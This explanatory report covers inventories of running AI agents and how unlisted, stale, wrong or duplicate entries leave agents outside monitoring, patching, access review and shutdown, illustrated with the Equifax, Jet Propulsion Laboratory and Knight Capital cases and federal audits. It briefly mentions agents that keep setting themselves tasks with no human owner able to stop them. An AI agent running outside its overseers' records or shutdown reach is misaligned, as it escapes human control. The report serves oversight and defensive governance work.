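# Inaccurate inventories of running AI agents and the oversight gaps they cause

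## What is a register of AI agents, and how can it be wrong?

A register of AI agents is the list of agents that an organisation or a public authority relies on for oversight. It resembles the older IT inventory, an organisation's list of its machines, applications and accounts. Security staff use such lists to decide what to monitor, what to update and whose access to check. A running agent that is not listed gets none of this attention unless a measure that does not depend on the list happens to cover it.

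### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, without a human directing every step. By this definition, software that reads a customer's email, looks up the order, issues the refund and files the correspondence is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a reply to the customer is not.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, give a practical definition for people who have to find agents on office computers. They define an agent as software that connects to a language model, over the internet or on the same machine, and has tools such as a command line, the file system or a browser. The software runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions and sends the result of each action back to the model, which picks the next step. Commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines both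 fit this definition.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents differently, as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. A script that sorts one mailbox every night meets Canale and Soulis's definition but might well fail one that requires complex goals. Two organisations with identical software could therefore keep registers of quite different lengths, both in good faith. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task, so people can disagree about what counts as one agent. The terminology is also changing. An executive order of September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI", so NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for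 Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* uses the term "SI agents".

### What the list records, and who uses it

The contents of the older kind of list, which covers machines and software, are well established. The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) puts an accurate inventory first among its recommended security controls (measures that prevent, detect or correct harm). Each machine's entry should give its name, hardware address, network address if fixed, owner, department, and whether it is approved to connect. NIST's discussion of the same requirement, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8*, adds software owners and version numbers.

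There is less agreement for agents, though the core is similar. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in large companies and found near-universal agreement that a register has to come first. It should record which agents exist, who owns them, where they are deployed and whether they are active. The interviewees also wanted a fuller "agent card" for each agent, covering the tools and other agents it interacts with, how autonomous it is, and evidence that it has no more access than its task needs. Ten interviews is a small sample, and both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The interviews are decent evidence of what practitioners want from a register, but not that many companies have one like it.

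"Registry" can also mean a directory for sharing agents. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes one where developers would publish, find and reuse agents, much as programmers already share software packages. Such a directory can be useful with only a fraction of the world's agents in it, but a register for oversight has to aim to include every agent within its remit, even those whose makers don't want to advertise them.

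Organisations use the register to decide what several of their controls will cover. For monitoring, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2022), tells federal agencies that they must know their assets before they can decide where to install endpoint detection and response, the software that watches individual machines for signs of attack. Patching, the repair of known flaws through software updates, also depends on the register. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the space research centre that Caltech runs for NASA, IT managers used a register of applications to schedule security scans and to decide which administrators to warn about a new flaw. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned in *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019) that unregistered systems might never receive the patches they needed.

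In an access review, a reviewer periodically works through a list of accounts or agents to check that each still needs its permissions. Incident responders use the list to find systems that resemble a compromised one. If a tool that agents use to read calendars has a flaw, for example, someone has to look up every agent that uses it. Shutdown is the last resort, and it requires knowing where the agent runs and who has the authority and the technical means to stop it. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees worried in particular about agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to hit the "kill switch".

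### Four kinds of error

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets out NIST's requirement for inventories in *Configuration Management*. An inventory must reflect the system accurately, include all of its components and count none of them twice. A register of agents can fail on each point, and each kind of failure does different damage.

An *unlisted agent* is running but has no entry in the register. This is the worst error because it affects every control that relies on the register. Nobody collects the agent's logs, updates its software, reviews its permissions or includes it in an emergency shutdown. Nobody gets a failure message either, because no tool attempted these tasks.

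A *stale entry* describes an agent that no longer runs. Usually it just wastes time, as when responders chase an agent that somebody switched off in March. It does more harm in access reviews, because a reviewer who sees an apparently active agent may renew its permissions, and its keys and passwords then stay valid with no legitimate user. The risk is greater where the register also controls access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from a trusted registry. Under that rule, a stale entry still permits access, so an attacker who steals the old key can work under a trusted name.

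A *wrong entry* describes a running agent but gets a detail wrong, and the detail determines which control suffers. If the version number is wrong, the agent misses a patch. If the permissions are wrong, the access reviewer approves something other than what the agent can do. If the owner is wrong, incident response and shutdown take longer, since the person who gets the call may have left years ago. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 54 of 153 open exemptions from security rules had gone to employees who no longer worked there. An agent's entry can go wrong in more ways than a laptop's. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) points out that an agent often extends across identity systems, the machine it runs on, stores of documents and connections to other services. Each of these can change without the others.

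*Duplicates* are two or more entries for one agent. They often come from automatic scanning. Open Security Architecture reproduces NIST's warning that a scan can find the same component twice, once under an IPv4 address and once under an IPv6 address. Duplicates inflate the total. They can also disrupt patching and access review when an administrator corrects one entry and marks the job as done, because the next person may rely on the other entry, which still has the old details.

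### Two routes to error

Much of the trouble with unlisted agents comes from *shadow IT*, technology that people use for work without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for IT. Canale and Soulis say it is well understood that shadow IT arises because business units need tools faster than the IT department can supply them, and that the people who bypass the department are rarely malicious. An agent introduced this way is missing from the register from its first day. It is also hard to find later from a list of installed products, because an agent can be a short script, which has no installer. An organization can decide what to do with such an agent only after finding it, and does not have to ban it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems in which some went out of use, some were replaced, and others stayed in use under the management of the IT department or the business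 unit.

*Configuration drift*, a change in a system's settings or software that leaves it different from its recorded or intended state, produces wrong entries. Suppose the register describes an agent that can read one team's calendar. In June a developer gives it permission to send email, to fix an urgent problem, and does not update the entry. The register still lists the agent and its correct owner, but the access reviewer sees a description from May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to log every change to an agent's identity and privileges and to audit regularly for drift.

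A register can become inaccurate in ways other than these two. An approved agent can go unlisted because an administrator forgot the paperwork, and stale entries usually come from retirements that nobody recorded. *Drift* is the general term for the growth of differences between a list and reality after the list was last correct. CIS limits drift in machine inventories by giving a score of zero to any inventory that nobody has updated for more than six months, regardless of its contents.

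### Coverage and entry accuracy

Two ratios describe how well a register matches the running agents:

- Coverage = listed running agents ÷ all running agents
- Entry accuracy = listed running agents ÷ all entries

A hypothetical company has 1,000 running agents and a register of 900 entries. 780 of the agents each match a separate entry.

| | Running | Not running |
|---|---|---|
| Has an entry | 780 | 120 (stale entries) |
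| Has no entry | 220 (unlisted agents) | – |

Coverage is 780 out of 1,000, or 78%. Entry accuracy is 780 out of 900, or about 87%. Even if the company's monitoring works on 98% of the listed running agents, it reaches only 764 agents, or about 76% of all those running.

A dashboard built from the register can't show the head of security how many running agents are unlisted, because it counts only registered ones. The dashboard starts with 900 entries, of which 764, or 85%, send logs. Someone investigates the 136 silent entries, finds that 120 are for agents that no longer run, and deletes those. The dashboard now shows 764 out of 780, or 98%. This is progress, since the stale entries are gone and the company knows about 16 running agents whose monitoring needs repair, but the calculation still leaves out the 220 unlisted agents. If employees started another 1,000 unlisted agents, the register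 would cover only 39% of running agents, and the dashboard would still show 98%. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees hoped that an inventory could double as a dashboard to show executives the extent of AI adoption, but it can show only the adoption that somebody has registered.

Comparing totals is not much better. Suppose the company learned from an independent source that it had about 1,000 agents. Its 900 entries would suggest 90% coverage, which is too high because the stale entries partly offset the unlisted agents. If the register had 100 more stale entries, 220 instead of 120, the totals would match, but more than a fifth of the agents would still be unlisted. The remedy is *reconciliation*, which means comparing two or more records of the same population, entry by entry, and resolving the differences.

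Even then, the result depends on what the second record contains. CIS asks organisations to divide the number of assets that are both listed and detected by the number detected, and calls the result an "accuracy score". This score estimates coverage, as the term is used here, by using detected assets in place of all running ones. If scans at the invented company found all 780 listed agents but only 70 of the 220 unlisted ones, the score would be 780 out of 850, or 92%. Agents that are hard to list are often hard to detect too, so overestimates like this are to be expected.

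An entry with the wrong owner still counts as a match in both ratios, so a register could score 100% on both and be useless in an emergency. Duplicate entries lower entry accuracy (30 extra copies would reduce it to 84%) but don't affect coverage. Neither ratio shows whether an unlisted agent only tidies a spreadsheet or can approve payments.

### Unlisted, unmonitored or missed

After an incident, people tend to say that the organisation "had no visibility". This can refer to any of three failures, only one of which is that an agent was missing from the register.

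The agent may have had no entry in the register. Similarly, in 2018 an attacker got into the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's network through a small, cheap computer that nobody had authorised to be there. The remedy is discovery, which means finding running agents or assets from the traces they leave, without relying on anyone to declare them.

Or the agent may have had an entry in the register but no working monitoring. CISA notes that a machine can drop out of a management tool just because it has been inactive. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, several members of the security team admitted they could not tell whether their logging software was capturing all the logs it should. The fault in these cases is in the monitoring, though a good register helps by giving the team something to check the incoming logs against.

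The remaining possibility is that monitoring covered the agent but missed the problem. In a 2016 intrusion at the same laboratory, encryption kept the network monitoring tools from identifying what the intruder was doing on a server. Fixing this kind of failure requires better detection, or access to the data in a form the tools can read, rather than a more complete list.

Suppose each of the invented company's 1,000 agents causes one problem, and monitoring catches 90% of the problems in the agents it reaches. The company catches 688 problems. It misses 220 because the agents were unlisted, 16 because monitoring did not work on a listed agent, and 76 because monitoring reached the agent but did not detect the problem. Perfect detection would catch the 76 but still miss the 220, and a security team that judged itself by its detection rate would have no reason to look for them.

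## How does an error in a list defeat a control?

A wrong list causes harm only when somebody relies on it. Investigators have traced the path from error to harm closely in three cases: the theft of consumer data from Equifax in 2017, the intrusion that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory discovered in April 2018, and 45 minutes of runaway trading by Knight Capital in 2012. None involved an AI agent, but Knight's comes closest because its software acted at high speed with nobody approving each step. Investigators rarely look into a wrong entry that did no harm, so these cases can show how list errors cause harm but not how often they do.

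In each case, the question is whether the harm would still have happened if the list had been correct and everything else had stayed the same, including how slowly people patched and how rarely they read their logs. A correct list would have helped only if the control had used it and somebody had then acted in time. It is easy to assume in hindsight that all of this would have happened.

### Equifax

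Equifax, one of the three large US credit reporting companies, compiles files on people's borrowing and sells the information to lenders. *Data Protection* (2018), a US Government Accountability Office investigation for Congress, reports that attackers obtained personal data on at least 145.5 million people. They got in through an online portal where consumers could dispute mistakes in their credit reports, which ran on Apache Struts, a common open-source toolkit for building web applications. On 8 March 2017 a US government team publicised a flaw in Struts that let outsiders run commands on a server.

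The next day Equifax's security staff emailed the warning to more than 400 people and told anyone running Struts to install the patch within 48 hours, according to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, a news story about a later House of Representatives investigation. The recipient list was out of date, and Equifax officials told GAO that the people responsible for patching the portal never received the email. An email to 400 people looks thorough, and the sender gets no error message when someone is missing from the list. The equivalent in a register of agents is an entry with the wrong owner.

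The mailing list mattered because Equifax seems to have had no reliable way to look up where it used Struts. IT World Canada reported that the company's IT and security teams each kept their own list of applications, and that when the company suspected an attack, it was surprised to learn that the portal used Struts. With an accurate software inventory, the security team could have found every copy and followed up with its administrator. Instead, Equifax relied on the email's recipients to identify themselves, which could work only if the addresses were right and each recipient knew what their own systems ran.

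A week later, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw but did not detect it on the portal. GAO's account does not establish whether the scan covered the portal. If the portal was missing from the list of targets, this was another inventory failure. But even a perfect inventory would not have helped if the scan examined the portal and failed to recognise the flaw.

On 13 May attackers began to extract data. They sent commands through encrypted channels the portal already used, so the commands blended in with ordinary traffic. They also found unencrypted usernames and passwords, and used them to get from the three databases associated with the portal to 48 unrelated ones. Over 76 days they ran about 9,000 queries and removed the results in small pieces.

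Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack. To inspect encrypted traffic, the device needed a digital certificate, an electronic credential that systems use to prove their identity. The certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, and nobody had replaced it. The House Oversight Committee put the lapse at 19 months in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). By either figure, encrypted traffic went uninspected throughout the theft, until an administrator doing routine checks installed a new certificate on 29 July. Once inspection resumed, the administrator noticed commands that were not part of normal operations, and Equifax took the portal offline the next day.

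The certificate may also have expired because of a list failure. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that House investigators found Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. One person's forgetfulness is unlikely to explain so many. Perhaps Equifax had no usable list of its certificates and their expiry dates, or perhaps nobody acted on a good list, in which case the list wasn't at fault.

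Correct lists would probably have prevented the theft. The first data was stolen 65 days after the email, so an administrator who received the notice could have missed the 48-hour deadline by two months and still patched the flaw in time. However, on 10 March unidentified people had scanned Equifax's systems, found the flaw on the portal, got in and confirmed that they could run commands, though they took no data. Equifax officials described the theft in May as a separate incident. But a patch does not remove intruders who already have access, so if the earlier ones had left themselves another way in, even prompt patching might have come too late.

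The Equifax breach also shows that fixing another control can help even while the lists are still wrong. On 29 July, Equifax still did not know that the portal used Struts, but installing one new certificate exposed the intrusion that same day. If the certificate had been valid in May, the theft might have lasted days instead of months, although the administrator would have had less suspicious traffic to notice. Separating the databases from each other would also have reduced the damage, by confining the attackers to three databases instead of 51.

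### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The missing entry at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory was for a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, which somebody had attached to the network without authorisation. The laboratory allows only registered and approved equipment on its internal network. When a device is registered, security officials vet it, and a manager has 30 days to assign it to a security plan and put the required protections in place. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that an attacker exploited the unauthorised device and also used the compromised account of an external user. The attacker went unnoticed for about ten months, reached two of the laboratory's three main networks and took 23 files, about 500 megabytes of data. Two of the files contained information on the Mars Science Laboratory mission that falls under US arms-export rules.

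Someone evidently plugged in unregistered equipment despite the rule against it. The laboratory scans its entire network at least once a month, so if staff kept to that schedule, about ten scans took place while the attacker was inside the network. The scans check for known weaknesses and can reveal that a device exists, but someone has to compare the results with the register to learn that nobody approved it.

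If someone had registered the Raspberry Pi, security officials could have refused it, and the attacker would have lost that way in. If they had approved it, registration would have helped less, because any weakness found in the device would have joined a long queue for repairs. When the laboratory's security staff find a weakness in a system, they open a ticket, and the system's administrator has at most 30 days to act. Yet the eight security plans that the auditors examined had 5,406 unresolved tickets, 5,182 of them under a single plan. Some projects also had standing permission to skip the monthly patches, in one case since 2008.

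The backlog contributed directly to the theft. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes the loss of the 23 files to the lack of a timely patch on one of the four systems that the attacker compromised. The unpatched flaw had the maximum severity score. The laboratory issued 16 tickets for the same flaw in March and April 2018. By September, five months after it discovered the intrusion, it had closed three, and it did not close the last until March 2019. The laboratory knew about the systems these tickets covered, so missing entries did not cause the delay.

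Even a perfect register of devices would have left the external user's account and the shared gateway as weaknesses. Foreign space agencies, contractors and universities use the gateway to reach some of the laboratory's mission systems, and the laboratory had not restricted each partner to the systems it had approval to use. The attacker was therefore able to move between several missions and into the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. The register would have closed one way in, but an attacker with a working account and months to search might well have found another.

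A complete register would not have guaranteed that anyone noticed, either. The auditors interviewed 11 system administrators. Nine believed that they no longer had to review their logs once a central tool was collecting them, and eight said they could not review them anyway because they had no access to the tool. But the staff who ran the tool regarded the administrators as the first line of defence.

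A different kind of missing record made the response harder, though it did not let the attacker in. NASA's Johnson Space Center, which handles human spaceflight, had a connection to the same gateway but lacked the required agreement describing it. Its security officials had to make an urgent decision without knowing exactly what they were connected to. In May 2018 they disconnected from the gateway altogether, because they feared that the attackers could move into Johnson's systems and send malicious signals to crewed missions. They reconnected in November and restored limited use of spacecraft data the following March. They told the auditors that an up-to-date agreement would have helped them decide, because it would have identified the systems and data at risk and the right people to contact.

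### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had a failure that involved no attacker. In *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure to one server out of eight. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The servers ran an automated router, which splits a customer's order into smaller orders and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a running count of the shares traded to determine when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would, if activated, keep sending orders no matter how many shares had already been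 traded.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody else reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. That server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

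A list of servers would not have prevented this, because all eight were in normal use and belonged on it. The mistake was about which software the eighth server ran. This was an unusual case of configuration drift, because the server departed from its intended state by staying the same while the other seven changed.

A list that gave each server's software version might have helped, depending on where the versions came from. If the technician had copied them from the installation plan, all eight entries would have wrongly shown the new code. The check had to read the version from each server before trading opened on 1 August. Knight began the installation on 27 July, so the error was at most five days old by then. The CIS scoring rule for machine inventories, which gives a zero only after six months without an update, would be far too lenient for an error like this.

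Power Peg was also something like an unlisted asset. Knight regarded it as retired, but it was still on the server and ready to run. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

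Other safeguards could have limited the loss even with the wrong code in place. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those going in, which would have shown millions going out and only 212 coming in. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic stop enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The main tool for monitoring these positions relied on people to notice a problem and did not display the limits, so they had to know them already.

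Knight had an inventory of its own controls. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, it criticised the firm for focusing its review of safeguards on compiling that inventory and making sure the controls worked as intended, while paying too little attention to risks such as a malfunction in the router.

### Root cause, or one cause among several?

One argument for treating inventory failure as the root cause is that many other security steps come after the inventory. The NASA Office of Inspector General cites a NIST framework in which an organisation first identifies what is on its network, then protects it, detects attacks, responds and recovers.

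Organisations add layers of defence in the hope that one will catch what another misses, but a second layer that uses the same list adds no protection for a system the list omits. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, and patching and monitoring each miss 100 of them. If the two controls miss systems independently, about 10 systems will be missed by both. If both controls rely on a list that omits those 100 systems, all 100 will be missed by both.

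The Raspberry Pi case fits this argument well, because one missing registration meant that security officials neither vetted the device nor were prompted to protect it. Equifax fits less well, because no single list accounts for all of its failures. A bad mailing list misdirected the patch notice, an expired certificate stopped the inspection of traffic, and the scan failed for a reason that may have been unrelated to either.

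Equifax argued for a much narrower cause, one technician's failure to install the patch. House investigators dismissed that argument, according to Tech Monitor, and the House Oversight Committee called the breach "entirely preventable". Equifax replied that the House report contained "significant inaccuracies", according to SiliconANGLE's *Congress finds Equifax failed to take basic security measures* (2018). GAO gave four main factors: failure to identify the flaw on the portal, failure to detect the attack, lack of separation between databases, and poor control over data such as passwords. Equifax officials added that nothing had limited the number of database queries. GAO took these factors from Equifax and its consultant and did not independently verify the company's controls, so this is partly Equifax's own diagnosis. It still fits the events better than blaming one technician does,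 because a single missed patch does not explain why the theft spread to 51 databases or lasted 76 days.

Part of the disagreement is about what "root cause" means. It can mean any failure without which the harm would not have happened, or would have been much smaller. Several failures in each case meet that definition, so it gives no reason to single out the list. The term can also mean the failure that explains the most other failures, and a bad list is more likely to qualify the more controls depend on it. Calling the list the root cause in this second sense is reasonable for the Raspberry Pi but weak for Knight, where the missing limits and the unread emails had nothing to do with the record of what was on the servers.

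The NASA Office of Inspector General described six notable attacks on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory between 2009 and 2018, and connected only the last to an unregistered device. It linked the 2009 theft to weak security settings, the 2014 attack to software that an administrator had failed to update, and the 2016 attack to a misconfigured website. In 2017 the attackers used a flaw the laboratory had not known about, on a server that nobody had patched on time and whose log the owner had not promptly reviewed. The Office gave no cause for the 2011 attack, in which intruders gained full access to 18 servers. Its accounts are brief and omit whether each server was in the laboratory's inventory, so some missing entries may have gone unmentioned. Still, the auditors were examining the inventory, and they would probably have connected more than one of the six attacks to it if missing entries had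 caused most of them.

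## How wrong are inventories when someone checks them?

In the audit that described the 2018 intrusion, the NASA Office of Inspector General (OIG) checked 13 Jet Propulsion Laboratory systems against the laboratory's equipment database and its registry of applications that people outside the laboratory can reach. The auditors could not find four of the 13 in the application registry, even though the laboratory bars unregistered equipment from its internal network, which should keep its register complete.

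When the auditors reported the four of 13 systems that they could not match to a registry entry, officials created an entry for one, corrected existing entries for two, and cut off outside access to the last, which did not meet the registry's criteria. At least two of the four therefore had entries, but with details so poor that auditors who knew what they were looking for could not match them to the systems.

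Four out of 13 does not establish an error rate of 31% across the 26,714 computer systems the laboratory had that December. The auditors used a judgmental sample, meaning that they picked the systems themselves instead of drawing them at random. They chose systems from a government scan for security weaknesses and from reports of critical systems. Systems in the scan may be worse documented than most, and critical systems may be better documented, so the sample could be biased in either direction by an unknown amount.

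Even a random sample of 13 would have been too small to estimate the error rate precisely. With four failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 61%. The auditors also checked in only one direction, starting with systems on the network and looking for them in the list. This could reveal unlisted systems and wrong entries, but not entries for systems that no longer existed.

### Rules without enforcement

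We can't tell much about the size of the problem from the 13 systems, but the auditors' interviews help explain it. The registration rule relied on system administrators to do the paperwork, and they were supposed to update the database every week. Eight of the 11 administrators responsible for the sampled systems kept their own spreadsheets and copied the information into the database by hand from time to time. One admitted to not entering new devices regularly, because the database's update function sometimes failed and the task was then forgotten. The administrators' spreadsheets may well be more accurate than the database, since the administrators use them, but they don't help the security staff, who work from the database.

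NASA OIG's *Audit of NASA's Policy and Practices* (2020) found that NASA had banned unauthorised devices from its networks since 2006 but did not routinely enforce the ban. In May 2020 the agency could count 53,839 connected devices that it supplied through a central contract, 18,207 that individual offices had bought, and 1,293 personal phones and tablets with access to its email. It listed the number of devices belonging to partners, such as contractors and universities, as "Unknown" because it had no authoritative source for the figure. NASA had installed technology to monitor unauthorised connections but had missed its December 2019 target for installing the controls to block them.

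### Scans of federal networks

Checking thousands of devices requires automatic tools. The US government's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which CISA runs, supplies them to federal agencies. The tools scan an agency's network, or monitor its traffic, and record the devices they detect.

Before contractors installed the programme's tools, each agency assembled data about its network in a "reading room", and the contractors used the data to price their bids. Agencies turned out to have about 44% more devices on average than they had expected, and some had several hundred percent more. Kevin Cox, an official on the programme, gave these figures in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *DHS cyber tool finds huge amount of ‘shadow IT’ in U.S. agencies*. In 2019, Cox said that agencies had found 75% more assets with the automated tools than with manual reporting, according to Nextgov's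 *DHS Cyber Monitoring Program Is Shedding Light on Agencies’ Shadow IT*.

These percentages are easier to compare with other studies when converted to coverage, the share of devices the agency knew about. If an agency expected 100 devices and has 144, it knew about 69% of them. If it has 175, it knew about 57%. CISA's *CDM Solutions for Federal Agencies* mentions cases in which the increase was 200%, so the agency knew about only a third of its devices.

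The change from 44% to 75% does not show that the lists got worse, because more agencies may have joined by 2019 or the two comparisons may have used different starting points. Cox was also promoting the programme and declined to say which departments had the most unknown devices.

A bigger worry is that both figures are based only on totals. Stale entries in the old lists would make the true coverage lower than 57%. Duplicates in the new counts would make it higher, and there were certainly duplicates. In 2020 GAO examined the tools at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. At one of the three, the tools had assigned two or more identifiers to about 40% of the devices in one part of the network. At that rate, 1,000 devices would produce at least 1,400 identifiers, and anyone who counted each identifier as a device would find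 a surplus of at least 40% even if the original list were perfect.

That is uncomfortably close to Cox's 44%, but double counting probably explains only part of the surplus. An anonymous source familiar with the work told CyberScoop that the installers found televisions, thermostats and an Xbox. The extra devices also enlarged the installation so much that officials had to modify contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the devices must have been real, though the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

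Cox pointed out that a programme office might have looked after its equipment well but never reported it to the chief information officer. The figures measure what the central IT office knew, which matters most for the controls that office runs.

The Department of Homeland Security has since carried out all six of GAO's 2020 recommendations to it, including one to make sure that each device had a single identifier. Yet when GAO surveyed 23 agencies for *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), 16 still reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as duplicates. Seven said they had to correct data by hand for their annual security reporting, three of them every time and four between 20% and 50% of the time. Five said the programme did not help them at all in managing what they had in the cloud, where agencies rent computing from a provider and may have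 no device on their own network to detect. These survey answers don't show how many inventory entries are wrong.

### Settings that nobody compared

GAO's 2020 review also shows why configuration drift is harder to measure than missing devices. Agencies may approve variations from the US government's published secure settings where their work requires them, so a setting that differs from the federal standard may be a deliberate exception. To tell drift from an exception, an agency has to compare its systems with its own approved settings.

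None of the three agencies fully compared its systems' settings with both the federal standard and its own variations. The Federal Aviation Administration compared 14 of the 19 operating systems on its network with the federal standard but only three with its own variations, partly because the government's risk score didn't account for agency variations. The Indian Health Service had documented its variations only for Windows and compared nothing with the federal standard. The Small Business Administration compared its settings with the federal standard but not with any variations of its own. GAO could report which comparisons were missing, but without them no agency could have known what share of its systems had drifted from the required settings.

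### Laptops, phones and former staff

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, published several checks of IT inventories in 2025 and 2026. Most concern ordinary office equipment, which should be easy to track because a laptop has a serial number and a purchase record.

The highest error rate comes from the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA). NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) is based on an export of the whole database, more than 25,000 records. Over 2,500 records had no asset tag, the number that links a record to a physical device, and 78% listed no user. Some devices were still assigned to people who had left. The database also included virtual machines, computers that exist only as software, though an official said they should not have been there.

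The 78% must include some records that were correctly left blank, since a laptop in a storeroom has no user, but stored equipment probably doesn't account for most of them. The evaluators traced the problem to 2022, when a contractor left and handed over an incomplete export of the data. NARA loaded it into a new system without promptly checking its accuracy, and later physical counts and staff surveys did not fully correct the records. Nor did anyone compare departing staff with the equipment list each month, because the operating procedure contained no instructions for doing so.

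The evaluators' figures come from the database alone. Checking the database is a quick way to find gaps in the entries, but it cannot detect a laptop that was never entered, and a complete record can still describe a lost laptop.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, found a far lower error rate when it compared its records with the physical equipment. In 2022 it could not account for 74 of 2,400 newly bought laptops, about 3%, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *The CFPB Can Enhance Its Processes for Storing and Disposing* (2025). Only one person had been checking deliveries, and staff had been slow to add new laptops to the inventory. The bureau then assigned two people to verify each delivery, installed card readers on the storeroom doors, and checked its unassigned devices every month.

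In February 2025 the bureau's inventory listed 1,671 unassigned laptops, tablets and phones. Of these, 18 were missing and another 17 had no known location. The bureau later accounted for 15 of the 17 and reported the other two missing, bringing the total to 20, or 1.2%. One would expect this improvement from frequent counting. However, the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covered a single purchase of new laptops and the later one a mixture of devices, more than half of them awaiting disposal. The auditors also left out the 4,789 devices that staff were using, which are presumably harder to count than those in a locked room.

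The Federal Reserve Board made the opposite error and left equipment out of its inventory. It kept 677 laptops, worth more than $1.4 million, in storage for eight months before staff entered them in the inventory in March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should More Effectively Manage and Secure Its Inventory* (2026). Laptops that have never been switched on don't need patches, so the main risk was unnoticed theft. The Board had no central inventory for this kind of equipment. The OIG found that the IT division managed laptops and hard drives for three divisions, while eight other divisions managed them for the remaining 11.

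Equipment lists are particularly prone to error when people leave. About 22,000 employees left the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) between April and July 2025, and they had more than 32,000 devices. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found 1,308 of these, or 4%, listed as unreturned in November 2025. The IRS then located 714 of them. Some may have come back late, but the list seems to have often been wrong about where devices were. By April 2026, 594 devices were still missing, just under 2% of the total. The auditors warned that nobody had erased the missing laptops and phones, which could hold taxpayers' data.

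The best example here of stale entries is an earlier IRS audit, which covered people rather than AI agents. The IRS listed 18,454 contractor employees as active in April 2023, but about 10% should have been marked as gone because their contracts had ended, according to The Washington Times (2024). Most of these entries seem to have done no harm. But 63 of the people had not returned their access cards, and 13 could still get into the network, including 12 who could open sensitive taxpayer files. In nearly 300 more cases, investigators could not tell what access the person still had because the IRS could not find the identification number it used to track them. Stale entries make such risks hard to find. Someone had to look through more than 1,800 names to identify the 13 people with network access, and there might have been others among those whose numbers were missing.

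### Stock records in shops

Retailers can count what is on the shelf, so they have studied record errors on a much larger scale than security departments have. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% inaccurate. A stock record gives the quantity of a product a store should have, so a record of 12 tins is wrong if there are 11.

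Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in error, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. The remaining 71% or so was within categories and stores. The small variation between stores suggests that careless store managers were not the main problem. Stores' auditing practices reduced the errors, while a complicated store environment and the way the retailer distributed its goods increased them. The factors that DeHoratius and Raman identified explained about two thirds of the variation between stores and between categories.

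The finding does not seem limited to one retailer. RGIS, a company that counts stock for shops, describes a study of about 100 stores and around a million product records, in which roughly 60% of the records were wrong. RGIS has a commercial interest in the subject, and it helped to fund ECR Community's *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing*, which appears to be the original report of the study. Records that were too high were off by 6.6 units on average, and those that were too low were off by 6.0. Errors like these largely cancel out in a total, as stale entries and unlisted agents do.

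*Inventory Record Inaccuracy in Grocery Retailing* (Rekik, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a stock count raised a store's sales by 11%. All of the increase came from products whose records had overstated the store's stock, probably because a system that shows six cartons of milk does not order more, even if the shelf is empty.

Some of this carries over to lists of IT assets and AI agents. A company with computerized records and a strong financial reason to keep them accurate can still get most of them wrong. Regular checks help, and the harm depends on what people or systems do with the record. But the most harmful type of error is different. A shop loses sales when its records show goods it does not have, an error similar to a stale entry in an IT or agent inventory, whereas a security team has more to fear from something that is running but not listed.

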